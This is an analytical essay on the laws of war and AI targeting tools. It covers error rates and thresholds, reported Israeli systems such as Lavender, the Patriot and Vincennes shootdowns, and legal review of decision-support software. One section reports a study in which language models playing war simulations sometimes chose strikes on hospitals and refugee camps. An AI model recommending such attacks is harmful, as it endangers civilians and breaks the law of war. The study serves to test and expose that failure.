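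Somebody then chooses how to classify people. Soldiers might judge people when they meet them, or analysts might read files themselves or work with a tool. Wolf stresses that there is no inherent reason for the tool to be worse. But if analysts working alone make fewer mistakes, using them is a possible precaution, and the army has to ask whether it can accept their slower pace.

The next choice is which features will separate fighters from civilians. The tool then uses those features to classify people, and a reviewer confirms or rejects the result. She can look at some of the underlying data and judge whether the conclusion is plausible, or check something the tool did not consider. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace the tool's whole calculation in the time military operations usually allow.

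The last things to check are the target's identity and location. If the tool marks a man as a fighter on Monday from his phone records, the force still has to establish on Thursday that the person entering a particular house is the same man. Traditional targeting usually requires either classifying a person as a fighter or identifying him, but not both. A soldier who sees an enemy uniform doesn't have to know the wearer's name, and a team hunting a named commander doesn't have to classify him again. When a tool marks people from data, both judgements have to be right, and the errors compound. If nine in ten people on the list are fighters and the tracking finds the right person nine times in ten, about 81% of strikes will reach a fighter whom the tool had correctly marked, assuming the two kinds of error are independent.

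NATO struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because it mistook the embassy for a different building. Nobody had decided that the embassy was a lawful target. Wolf argues that the duty to verify must cover every stage, because sloppy identification could otherwise undo careful legal work. This is hard to dispute, since a failure at any stage can kill the same people. But it leaves the commander dependent on checks by people she may never meet, such as the engineers who chose the features, because a reviewer who is given only a name and a score can't correct a badly chosen feature.

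### Proxy features and the threshold

Wolf distinguishes features that make someone a lawful target from proxy features, which only indicate that someone is one. Carrying munitions for an armed group may make a person a lawful target, so a tool that detects this act has detected the legally decisive fact. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's forces, and a uniform is a proxy feature because it only indicates that they do. In a war between regular armies that require their own troops, and only them, to wear the uniform, Wolf thinks it is so reliable a sign that the remaining doubt can practically be ignored. Fighters who dress like everyone else have no feature that identifies them nearly as reliably.

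A tool can combine many weak signs. In Wolf's example, each of ten features makes membership of an armed group only slightly more likely, but 90% of the people who show all ten are members. With nine features the figure may be 80% or 75%, depending on which nine, and with eight it may be 70%. A feature can also count against membership. If the group has no female members, being female might reduce the probability to 0.1%. Real systems probably combine far more features in far more complicated ways.

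Someone must decide what score is high enough for the tool to mark a person as a target. Wolf imagines a tool that looks for a set of features. Of the people who show all the features, 99% are fighters, but only half of all fighters show them all. If the army requires the full set, 1% of the people on its list are civilians and half of all fighters are left off. If it requires only 90% of the features, it catches more fighters but also marks more civilians. Even a specialist writing carefully about error can confuse two different error rates. Wolf defines his "rate of false positives" as the share of non-targets that the tool wrongly marks, but in this example he calculates the share of marked people who are civilians.

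The same trade-off applies in the invented city. The middle row below shows the tool already described. The other rows assume that a high threshold marks 50% of the fighters and 0.1% of the civilians, and that a low threshold marks 97% of the fighters and 3% of the civilians.

| Threshold | Fighters marked | Fighters missed | Civilians marked | Civilian share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 10,000 | 980 | 9% |
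| Middle | 18,000 | 2,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| Low | 19,400 | 600 | 29,400 | 60% |

The averages in the last column make the additional names look more accurate than they are. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 21,000 people, of whom 19,600 (93%) are civilians, or 14 for each extra fighter. An officer who knows only that the middle list was 65% right could easily assume that the additions are about as accurate. Whoever moves the threshold is deciding how many civilians to endanger for each additional fighter.

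### Which checks does the law require?

Article 57 requires commanders to do everything "feasible", a word states have defined to include both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf applies this definition by comparing the number of civilians a check saves from death or injury with its military disadvantages, such as the time and analysts it uses, the added risk to troops and the real targets that escape. He considers a check feasible, and therefore obligatory, when the humanitarian benefit outweighs those disadvantages.

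In one of Wolf's examples, a better set of features halves the number of civilians on the list but takes longer to develop and run. If two in ten of the people marked are civilians, halving the error takes 100 civilians off a list of 1,000. If only one in a hundred is a civilian, it takes off five. The same delay might be worth accepting in the first case but not in the second. The army therefore has to measure the tool's error first, because otherwise nobody can work out what any further check would gain. Wolf adds that if the error is extremely high and the operators don't correct it, using the tool may amount to an indiscriminate attack.

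The reviewer in the invented city removes 4,900 civilians from the list, but she also removes 900 fighters. If each file takes half an hour, reviewing all 27,800 takes 13,900 hours, or about four weeks for fifty analysts working ten hours a day. An army that will need months to attack so many people has little basis for claiming that it lacks four weeks to review the files.

It is less clear whether other lawyers should accept the test. Wolf can cite the standard commentaries for his premise that military considerations count, but weighing a check's benefit against its burden is his own step. Neither the Protocol nor the definition that states recorded includes it. The definition's criterion is whether a precaution is practicable in the circumstances. A lawyer could accept that and still deny that an army may skip a practicable check because it is too burdensome. Wolf acknowledges that his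 reading would make Article 57 differ from most rules of IHL, under which a state can't plead that compliance is too burdensome. He also says that his weighing differs from the proportionality test because benefit and burden don't have to be in balance, though someone still has to decide which prevails. And an attack must meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality however burdensome the checks would have been.

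The test also has a practical weakness, because the military disadvantage of checking depends largely on the army's own plans. If a headquarters demands two hundred targets a day, every minute of review looks like a harmful delay, and the demand becomes an excuse for not checking. The comparison makes sense only if it counts real military losses, such as a launcher that fires again because the strike came too late, and leaves out missed quotas.

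### Lavender, "Where's Daddy?" and the Gospel

The fullest public account of such a list in use is +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024). The magazine and its partner Local Call relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war that began in October 2023 and had worked with AI-generated targets. Fortune (2024) could not verify what the officers said. Wolf sensibly uses the account as an illustration without assuming that it is true.

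According to the officers, Lavender processed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It was trained on data about known members. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and features that might raise a score, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. In mid-October 2023 the Israeli military told everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave. If Lavender did use changes of address, that feature must have become much less useful for identifying militants within days.

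An officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the system marked 37,000 people at its peak. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, he said, the list began to fill with police and civil defence workers. Another source said the team training the system had used data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. In Wolf's terms, the legal category was already loosely defined before the tool classified anyone.

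The best-known error rate for Lavender is 10%. The sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found it right about 90% of them, after which the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence. Because the staff sampled only people already on the list, the 10% is a false discovery rate, meaning the share of selected people who were wrongly selected. The false-positive rate is the share of all civilians who were wrongly selected, and a rate of 10% would have put more than 200,000 of Gaza's civilians on the list. If a tenth of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly selected, that was 3,700 people, or less than 0.2% of the civilian population, so the same tool could have been described as 99.8% accurate.

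A post for the Lieber Institute at West Point likewise concludes that the army may have misidentified thousands of civilians. But the estimate of 3,700 is less certain than it looks. The checkers sampled the tool's output at one threshold, and the list probably became less accurate whenever officers lowered that threshold. They also checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its military wing. If they used the broader definition, they may have counted policemen as correct identifications. The true error rate could also be lower, for instance if they recorded an error whenever they couldn't confirm that a man was a member. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence institute, finds no indication that anyone corrected the model while it was in use.

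B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. At that speed, ten officers could clear 37,000 names in less than three eight-hour days. The check could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a civilian man, so it would miss many of the errors that the sources listed, such as the marking of civil defence workers, militants' relatives and residents who shared a name and nickname with an operative.

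"Where's Daddy?" reportedly tracked the people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them reached home. Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function but could not establish how it works. It argues that phone location data alone cannot show that a specific person is in a specific place, partly because people in war zones change phones and numbers. B. said most of the mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Checking a sample only for whether the names on the list belonged to Hamas members might have missed these identification errors entirely, in which case more than 10% of strikes were on the wrong person.

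Even when an alert was correct, a strike could kill civilians, because the alert meant the man was now at home, usually with his family. One officer gave the example of a house with one operative and ten civilians. Better classification would not help those ten, whom the proportionality rule and the duty to minimise incidental harm are supposed to protect.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings as targets. Human Rights Watch, drawing on media reports, says the system's targets include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the army attacked to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. If that is accurate, the fault lies in treating the homes and power targets as lawful targets. Even if a tool identified such buildings without error, attacking one would still be unlawful unless it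 met the definition of a military objective.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this description. In their statement in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they call Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and deny using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. In a longer account, the IDF (2024) explain that a trained analyst must identify every target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides on the strike after an individual assessment of the expected harm. They add that a person's presence in Lavender can't be the sole basis for an attack, and that an analyst must independently examine any suggestion from Habsora. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) presents both versions and cites Israeli academics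 Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who call the tools only "a very preliminary" part of the process.

Much of both accounts can be true, because the IDF describes what its regulations require and the officers describe what they did under pressure in the first weeks of a war. They are harder to reconcile on one point. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool was trained on data about people the military already suspected, then used to look for similar people among everyone else. Such training data contain no confirmed civilians, so engineers can't count the false positives from the data alone, and somebody has to investigate a sample by hand.

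Several things remain unverified. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used the tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. Nobody outside the military can say how many people died because of a Lavender score. Only the unnamed officers have described the sample check, and the IDF's account gives neither an error rate nor a review time. The officers disagree about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and then stopped. By the others' account, the army began to adopt Lavender's lists automatically at about that time.

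### How sure must a commander be?

Even a commander who knew all these rates would still need to know how much doubt the law allows. The Protocol's presumptions in case of doubt do not specify a probability, and Wolf asks what probability is enough but does not answer.

Taken literally, "in case of doubt" means any doubt at all. No army could fight under that rule, because the signs used to identify targets are never perfectly reliable. Even a man in enemy uniform might be a civilian wearing a soldier's coat for warmth.

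A looser reading applies the presumption only when the doubt is substantial. That resolves the coat example, though "substantial" still needs a definition. A 22% chance that someone is a civilian surely qualifies and a 0.1% chance surely doesn't, but many real targeting decisions fall between those figures.

One can also ask whether the attacker has reasonable grounds to believe that the person is a fighter, as the ICTY's judges did in the Galić case. This standard differs from the absence of substantial doubt when the commander has little information. A commander who knows almost nothing about a man may have no particular reason to doubt that he is a fighter, but she also has no grounds to believe it, so on this standard she may not attack.

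The presumption in the US *Law of War Manual*, as revised in 2023, seems closest to a standard of reasonable belief. To set the presumption aside, commanders need evidence pointing to a target, but they don't have to remove every doubt. That leaves open whether a high score from a tool could be enough evidence by itself.

"More likely than not" is too weak a standard. In the invented city, a name on the first list has, on average, a 65% chance of belonging to a fighter. If that were enough, the commander could attack all 27,800 people on the list while expecting about 9,800 of them to be civilians, and the presumption of civilian status would protect almost nobody the tool had marked.

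The required accuracy probably cannot be set as a single percentage, because the duty to verify applies to each target, and an average for the whole list is weak evidence about a man who scored just above the threshold. It also matters whether a 10% doubt remains after every practicable check or whether nobody tried to reduce it. One of the officers who used Lavender told +972 Magazine that even without certainty about a particular person, "you know that statistically it's fine". If the officers' account is true, the practice was hard to reconcile with the duty to verify even if 90% accuracy would have been enough, because the raw intelligence existed and nobody required the officers to look at it.

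### When the recommendation itself is unlawful

A tool can also identify a target correctly and still recommend an unlawful attack. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested three off-the-shelf large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for this kind of failure. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1.

Each of the three models went through 30 simulated crises, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In every simulation, one model played all six fictional nations for 14 turns. On each turn, a nation could choose up to three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen of those actions were strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power facilities, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

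| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

For the number of civilian strikes, only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically significant. Drinkall also estimated the death toll of each civilian or dual-use strike from three similar past attacks. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so the models accepted more civilian harm as the crisis went on. The estimates are rough, and he treats them only as a way to compare models.

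Six nations with three actions each over 14 turns make at most 252 choices per simulation. Choosing at random from the menu would produce about 42 civilian strikes, so even LLaMA avoided civilian targets most of the time, but any such strike is unlawful. However, half the menu consisted of strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression, and he had no human players for comparison. The experiment shows that these models sometimes choose forbidden targets when offered them, but not how often a military system would do so or whether officers would do better.

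The results don't cover newer models such as GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. Drinkall also didn't test any model adapted for military planning, such as Scale AI's Defense LLaMA, or any version of Anthropic's Claude, although he lists Anthropic among the companies with US defence contracts.

If a recommendation to bomb a hospital names the target as a hospital, an attentive reviewer can see the legal problem without investigating. Dual-use strikes, which all three models chose much more often, would take her far more time to review. Whether a bridge is a lawful target depends on who is using it and what its loss would do to the town, and she can't tell either from its name.

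## Does the type of weapon change what is acceptable?

The Protocol's rules on verification, precautions and proportionality are the same for a missile, a bomb and a shell, although some treaties ban or restrict particular weapons, such as incendiaries. The weapon changes the facts the commander applies those rules to. If a tool wrongly labels a bridge as a military supply route, for example, the weapon largely determines how many people the mistake kills and whether anyone can correct it after launch.

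### Four weapons and the cost of a mistake

Firing an interceptor at an incoming missile seems to be the easiest case to justify. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that forces have so far used automated defences mainly against enemy missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. For example, Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, can search for a threat, track it and fire without an operator's input. If the computer has mistaken noise for a missile, the interceptor may hit nothing. Holding fire usually seems more dangerous, because a real missile would get through.

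A small guided missile aimed at a lorry kills the people in the cab and perhaps someone standing beside it. With some models, the operator watches through a camera until impact and can steer the missile into an empty field if a child climbs out. The operator can therefore sometimes fulfil the duty to cancel or suspend an attack even after launch, though there may be very little time to do so, as with the first bomb at the Grdelica bridge.

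A large bomb dropped on the warehouse would kill most of the people inside, whatever they were doing there. If it flies to stored coordinates and nobody can redirect it, the commander has to finish her checks before release. She also depends on the software for more, because it has to be right about the drones, the family upstairs and the people in the houses opposite.

With artillery fired over an area, an error about the location can do as much harm as an error about the target. Gunners can't call back a shell. They can stop firing once an observer reports that the first rounds are landing on a farm, but that is too late to protect anyone there from those rounds. Shells also scatter, so they can hit a house next to an enemy gun even when the gun has been correctly identified.

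The expected harm from misidentifying a target depends on how many people the weapon kills. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that the staff have misidentified the target, and that everyone the weapon kills in that case is a civilian. A weapon that kills 2 people would then kill an expected 0.2 civilians through misidentification, and one that kills 20 would kill an expected 2. To lower the second figure to 0.2, the staff would have to cut the chance of misidentification to 1%.

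That calculation leaves out bystanders. Suppose the target is two fighters, correctly identified. The small missile would kill only them, but the large bomb would also kill 18 civilians nearby.

| | Small missile (kills 2) | Large bomb (kills 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed if the target is wrong | 2 | 20 |
| Civilians killed if the target is right | 0 | 18 |
| Expected civilian deaths at a 10% chance of misidentification | 0.2 | 18.2 |
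| Expected civilian deaths at a 1% chance of misidentification | 0.02 | 18.02 |

Better identification removes nearly all the expected harm from the small missile and almost none from the large bomb. A commander considering the bomb therefore needs a reliable estimate of who is nearby even more than a reliable label, because proportionality may forbid the attack even if the label is certainly right. A late check also reduces the expected toll from the small missile, from 0.2 to 0.1 if the operator notices half of all misidentifications in time to divert it.

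None of these figures is a legal threshold. A commander must still make every feasible check when the expected toll is 0.2, and may not lawfully fire even a small warhead at someone who is probably a civilian. An army with small weapons may also fire more often. At the same error rate, ten strikes with the small missile have an expected toll of 2.0 wrongly targeted civilians, the same as one strike with the large bomb.

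The numbers are relevant to the choice of weapon, which is one of the precautions in Article 57. If a commander has done every practicable check and still has some doubt about what is in the lorry, she has a good reason to prefer a missile she can divert. But if the doubt is serious enough to trigger the presumption of civilian status, she may not attack with either weapon.

### How closely the software is tied to the launcher

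The number of human steps between the tool's output and the strike also matters. When a tool shows its advice on a separate screen, somebody has to read it, decide, and pass an order to a crew. Each step takes time and gives another person a chance to object. Blanchard and Bruun describe experimental programmes that remove some of these steps by connecting the software to a fire-control system, so that it cues a weapon automatically. A person may still have to press the button, but the weapon is already aimed by then, and she may find it easier to ask whether the aim is good than whether the target is hostile.

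The Patriot air-defence system can either advise its operator or fire automatically. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on such systems, most recently for the US Army, explains the difference in *Patriot Wars*. In automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it, so an operator who is confused, distracted or slow permits an attack that she would have prevented in the manual mode, which Hawley calls semi-automatic.

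A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American missile defence system of the 1970s. Safeguard's designers meant it to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the air is more crowded and objects are much easier to confuse. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to take part in every step, and after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, the Army came to rely on automatic fire.

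Automatic fire also makes it unclear when the commander verifies the target. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the particular person or object under attack. An operator who tells a system to engage any ballistic missile has chosen a category, but nobody has yet checked the object that will appear on the radar ten minutes later. Sari concludes that the operator cannot fully meet the duty when she activates the system. The ICRC, on his account, suggests that she must meet it before launch. If both are right, the law would rarely allow a weapon to select its own targets from a category, except perhaps where nothing else could plausibly fit that category. Sari avoids this result by treating verification as a task that people and machines divide between them and that continues after activation.

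### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three crew members. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry's findings.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar display showed a Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement, and killed both men in the jet.

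The inquiry traced the false symbol to the criteria in Patriot's computer. Programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so they were very broad, and a Tornado descending to land fit them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The identification query was a weaker check than it seemed. It failed partly because the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The aircraft could also have answered a second, unencrypted query, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The computer also counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the symbol and the missing reply were not independent evidence, though the crew may have thought they were.

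The battery was also badly isolated, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring unit. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. They could also have waited, and the inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

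*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, reports that US Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures. This is compatible with the British findings, because a crew with one minute, a hostile symbol and no reply may have acted reasonably on what they knew, even though others had given them poor criteria and too little information.

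Commanders then tried to add a safeguard. Hawley reports that they had Patriot units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, so that nothing would fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Later in the invasion, interference between radars made a false ballistic missile appear on the display. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the interceptor destroyed the jet. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) identifies the dead pilot as Nathan White.

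A false alarm about an object that does not exist can therefore cause harm. The ability to abort an interceptor in flight protects people only if somebody learns of the mistake before impact, and it didn't help in this case. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it thought he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

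Defense Science Board (2005), a report by an advisory committee to the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements were clear successes and the ninth was a probable one, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. If an army had switched off its Patriots to avoid accidents, it might have lost far more than three people.

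But those nine missiles came amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, an error rate of 0.005% of flights but 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units. The two rates differ so widely because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, the same kind of imbalance as in the invented city. The board judged that a largely automatic protocol, suited to heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for these conditions, and it called for more operator oversight and control.

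Some of the trouble with Patriot was foreseeable. Hawley's (2007) study for the US Army, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that a series of earlier tests had shown the system misclassifying aircraft, but that crew training never included the results. The Army's inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

### The *Vincennes* and the claim that defence is safe

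The Tornado and the F/A-18 were military aircraft, so the shootdowns show more about how such systems fail than about the protection of civilians. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the Navy's most sophisticated computerised battle management system.

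The first official account made the attack sound well founded. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the airliner was outside the commercial air corridor and heading directly for the ship at about 450 knots. He added that radar operators had received "electronic indications" of an F-14 fighter.

The Navy's inquiry contradicted much of this in its report, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The defence secretary approved its findings that August. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that the airliner was flying slowly and climbing inside a civilian corridor. The crew misinterpreted the Aegis data on its altitude, speed and bearing, and concluded that it was flying at fighter speed and descending for a possible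 attack. The captain, Will Rogers, ordered two missiles launched when the airliner was nine miles away.

The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time, and the inquiry found that the crew were under severe stress. It faulted one officer for not adequately verifying the information he passed to the captain. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe explained that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. The Protocol's presumption of civilian status instead requires evidence that the aircraft is a military target. A captain who fears an imminent attack will find that hard to apply, but demanding more proof of innocence will lead him to shoot down more civilian aircraft.

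The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a computer that was wrong. The *Vincennes* inquiry mainly blamed how people read the data, so the crew might have spared the airliner if they had relied more closely on the computer's figures. Giving operators more control, as the Defense Science Board recommended for Patriot, would therefore not prevent every such accident. More control helps when the operator has better information than the machine or more time to think, and the *Vincennes* crew seem to have had neither.

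Both cases weaken the claim that defensive systems are the safe use of automation. That claim assumes such systems fire only at military objects, which is their purpose, but other aircraft may also be in the sky. Over open sea with no air traffic, a fast object heading for a warship is very likely a threat. Over Kuwait in 2003 or the Gulf in 1988, an object on the radar could easily be an ally or an airliner, and incoming fire left little time to find out. The problem is not limited to old equipment. Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* had apparently shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024, though both aviators ejected safely.

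Patriot and Aegis are also not modern learning systems, so their error rates don't carry over to a tool that recognises lorries. But operators are more inclined to trust a wrong label when it comes with a warning, a deadline and a launcher ready to fire, and that effect probably does carry over.

### Does decision support need legal review?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A Patriot battery is a weapon, but a program that ranks warehouses on a headquarters screen is harder to classify because it does not fire anything.

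The ICRC wants states to review much of this software. According to Blanchard and Bruun, it treats decision support built into a weapon platform as a "means" of warfare, and decision support that influences how forces use their weapons as a "method". The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska also argues for reading the duty to review broadly, so that it can cover decision support even though such software is not itself a weapon.

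It would be absurd to require legal review of everything that influences how forces use weapons, since that would include every map and weather forecast. One sensible limit would be to review software that assesses facts the law requires the commander to determine, such as what a building is or how many civilians are inside. The warehouse tool would need review under that test, but a program that schedules lorry maintenance would not. A narrower rule covering only software wired to a launcher would be easier to apply, but it would exclude tools like Lavender, whose lists could reportedly lead forces to bomb a house without any electronic link between the software and the weapon.

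State practice does not resolve the dispute. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that states and experts have yet to address the question systematically. It is also unsettled whether states outside the Protocol have a duty to review anything. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) says that Article 36 arguably reflects customary law and would therefore bind those states too, but acknowledges that scholars disagree.

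A review can catch faults in the design. In a thorough review of Patriot, reviewers could have asked why the criteria for identifying missiles were broad enough to include a descending aircraft, and whether ordering a launcher to be made ready should be able to make it fire. For the warehouse tool, reviewers could check which proxy features it uses and whether its display distinguishes observations from predictions. They could then approve it only for some uses, for example allowing it to flag vehicles for an analyst but not to cue a weapon.

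Reviews are much less likely to catch faults in how a weapon is used. No review of Patriot's design would have revealed that one battery's communications equipment was still in transit, or that its crew lacked a set of codes. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle have passed a formal review, and that the problem lies more in how forces use such tools in the targeting cycle, at great speed and volume. Officers can make a lawfully approved tool dangerous without changing its code if they lower a threshold or shorten the time for each file. Wood and colleagues argue more generally that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, because that usually depends more on the context and on the limits that users observe.

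The tool or its use may also change after approval. A model that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did when lawyers reviewed it. Project Maven, an American program, began as a tool for analysing video, but operators later experimented with it and used it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey argue that such a shift requires a new review, and that a single check before deployment is not enough for systems that change. They are surely right about Maven, because its new use had far graver consequences than the old one.

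Repeated review also has limits in wartime. Commanders in Iraq changed how they used the Patriot in the middle of a campaign, putting its launchers on standby but leaving the system in automatic mode, to prevent another accident. A reviewer who knew the system well might have spotted within an hour that an order to bring the launchers to "ready" was now effectively an order to fire. The officer who gave that order either did not know this or forgot.

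## Does the place of fighting change what is acceptable?

A commander has to check a target whether it is in a city, in a desert or at sea, but the same output from the same tool can be stronger evidence in some places than in others. Its strength depends on how many civilians are present, how clearly lawful targets differ from them, and how closely conditions match the data engineers used to build and test the tool. For example, a tool that engineers tested only in green farmland may make more mistakes in a desert, even if few civilians are there.

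### How many civilians are present?

The tool from the invented city finds 90% of fighters and wrongly marks 1% of civilians as fighters. Suppose an army uses it on a trench line with 1,000 people, of whom 900 are fighters. It would mark 810 fighters and 1 civilian. In a city district with 1,000 people, of whom 20 are fighters, it would mark 18 fighters and about 10 civilians.

| Fighters per 1,000 people | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Civilian share of the list |
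|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 810 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 500 | 450 | 5 | 1% |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 20 | 18 | 10 | 35% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 85% |

The tool marks one civilian in a hundred in every row, so an individual civilian runs the same risk wherever the army uses it. But how far the commander can rely on a mark depends on the place. On the trench line only one mark in 811 is wrong, and she can probably defend acting on a mark if a drone camera shows nothing to contradict it. In the city district about one mark in three is wrong, so a mark gives her a reason to investigate a man but not to attack him.

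The figures also depend on where the staff draw the boundary. Suppose they add a village behind the trenches, with 4,000 civilians and no fighters. The tool now marks 810 fighters and 41 civilians, so about 5% of the list is wrong. The 5% figure is wrong for both places, because almost every mark in the trenches is right and all 40 in the village are wrong. A commander should ask for the error rate in the smallest area for which the staff can estimate it, especially where a military site is next to homes or a school.

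### How clearly do lawful targets stand out?

The table assumes the tool works equally well everywhere, but a real tool would probably do worse in the city. On the trench line it can look for uniforms and armoured vehicles. Where fighters dress like their neighbours, it has to use weaker signs, such as phone contacts and movements, and civilians who live among fighters share many of these. A baker who delivers to a militia's kitchen visits the same buildings as its members, and a nurse may get calls from wounded men. If the tool finds only 60% of the fighters in the city district and wrongly marks 5% of the civilians, it marks 12 fighters and 49 civilians, so civilians make up 80% of the list.

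Even in uniform, army medics and soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are protected from attack under IHL. If engineers count a tool as correct whenever it marks someone in uniform as a target, it can score perfectly in tests and still mark such a wounded soldier. On the trench line, someone therefore still has to look at what the person is doing.

### How well do the tests match the battlefield?

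Engineers usually test a tool on examples that resemble the ones it learnt from, so the result shows how well it handles similar cases. On the battlefield, however, snow may hide the outline of a vehicle, the enemy may buy a new type of lorry, or a drone may film from a lower angle than the cameras in the test. Differences in people's habits matter as much as differences in how things look. A program that predicts how many people will be in a market at a given hour will make mistakes if it learnt from towns with a different weekend.

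The commander may get no warning of the mismatch, because a model can give a high score to something unlike its training data. Suppose families begin to share phones because the shops have run out of them, and the tool's false-positive rate rises from 1% to 5% while it still finds 90% of fighters. On the trench line, the list now has 5 civilians among 815 names, or 0.6%. In the city district, it has 49 among 67, or 73%. The higher false-positive rate hardly matters on the trench line, but it makes the city list useless as a basis for attack.

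The number of marks in the district has also jumped from 28 to 67. A headquarters that wants more targets could easily mistake this for better performance. Its staff could check by running the tool on 500 residents they know to be civilians. The error rate from the tests at home still seems to hold if the tool marks about 5 of them, but not if it marks 25. Without a local check like this, the staff are guessing at the tool's error rate in the district, even if the tests at home were excellent.

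### Four settings compared

| Setting | Civilians | How targets stand out | Likely mismatch with tests | Reasonable use of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Few, on merchant ships and fishing boats | Warships have distinctive shapes and radar signals | Bad weather, decoys, heavier traffic | Strong evidence if no civilian ship fits the data |
| Air-defence zone | Usually none, but hundreds in one airliner | Missiles often stand out by speed and path, aircraft less so | Busier skies than on the test range | Strong evidence against missiles, much weaker against aircraft |
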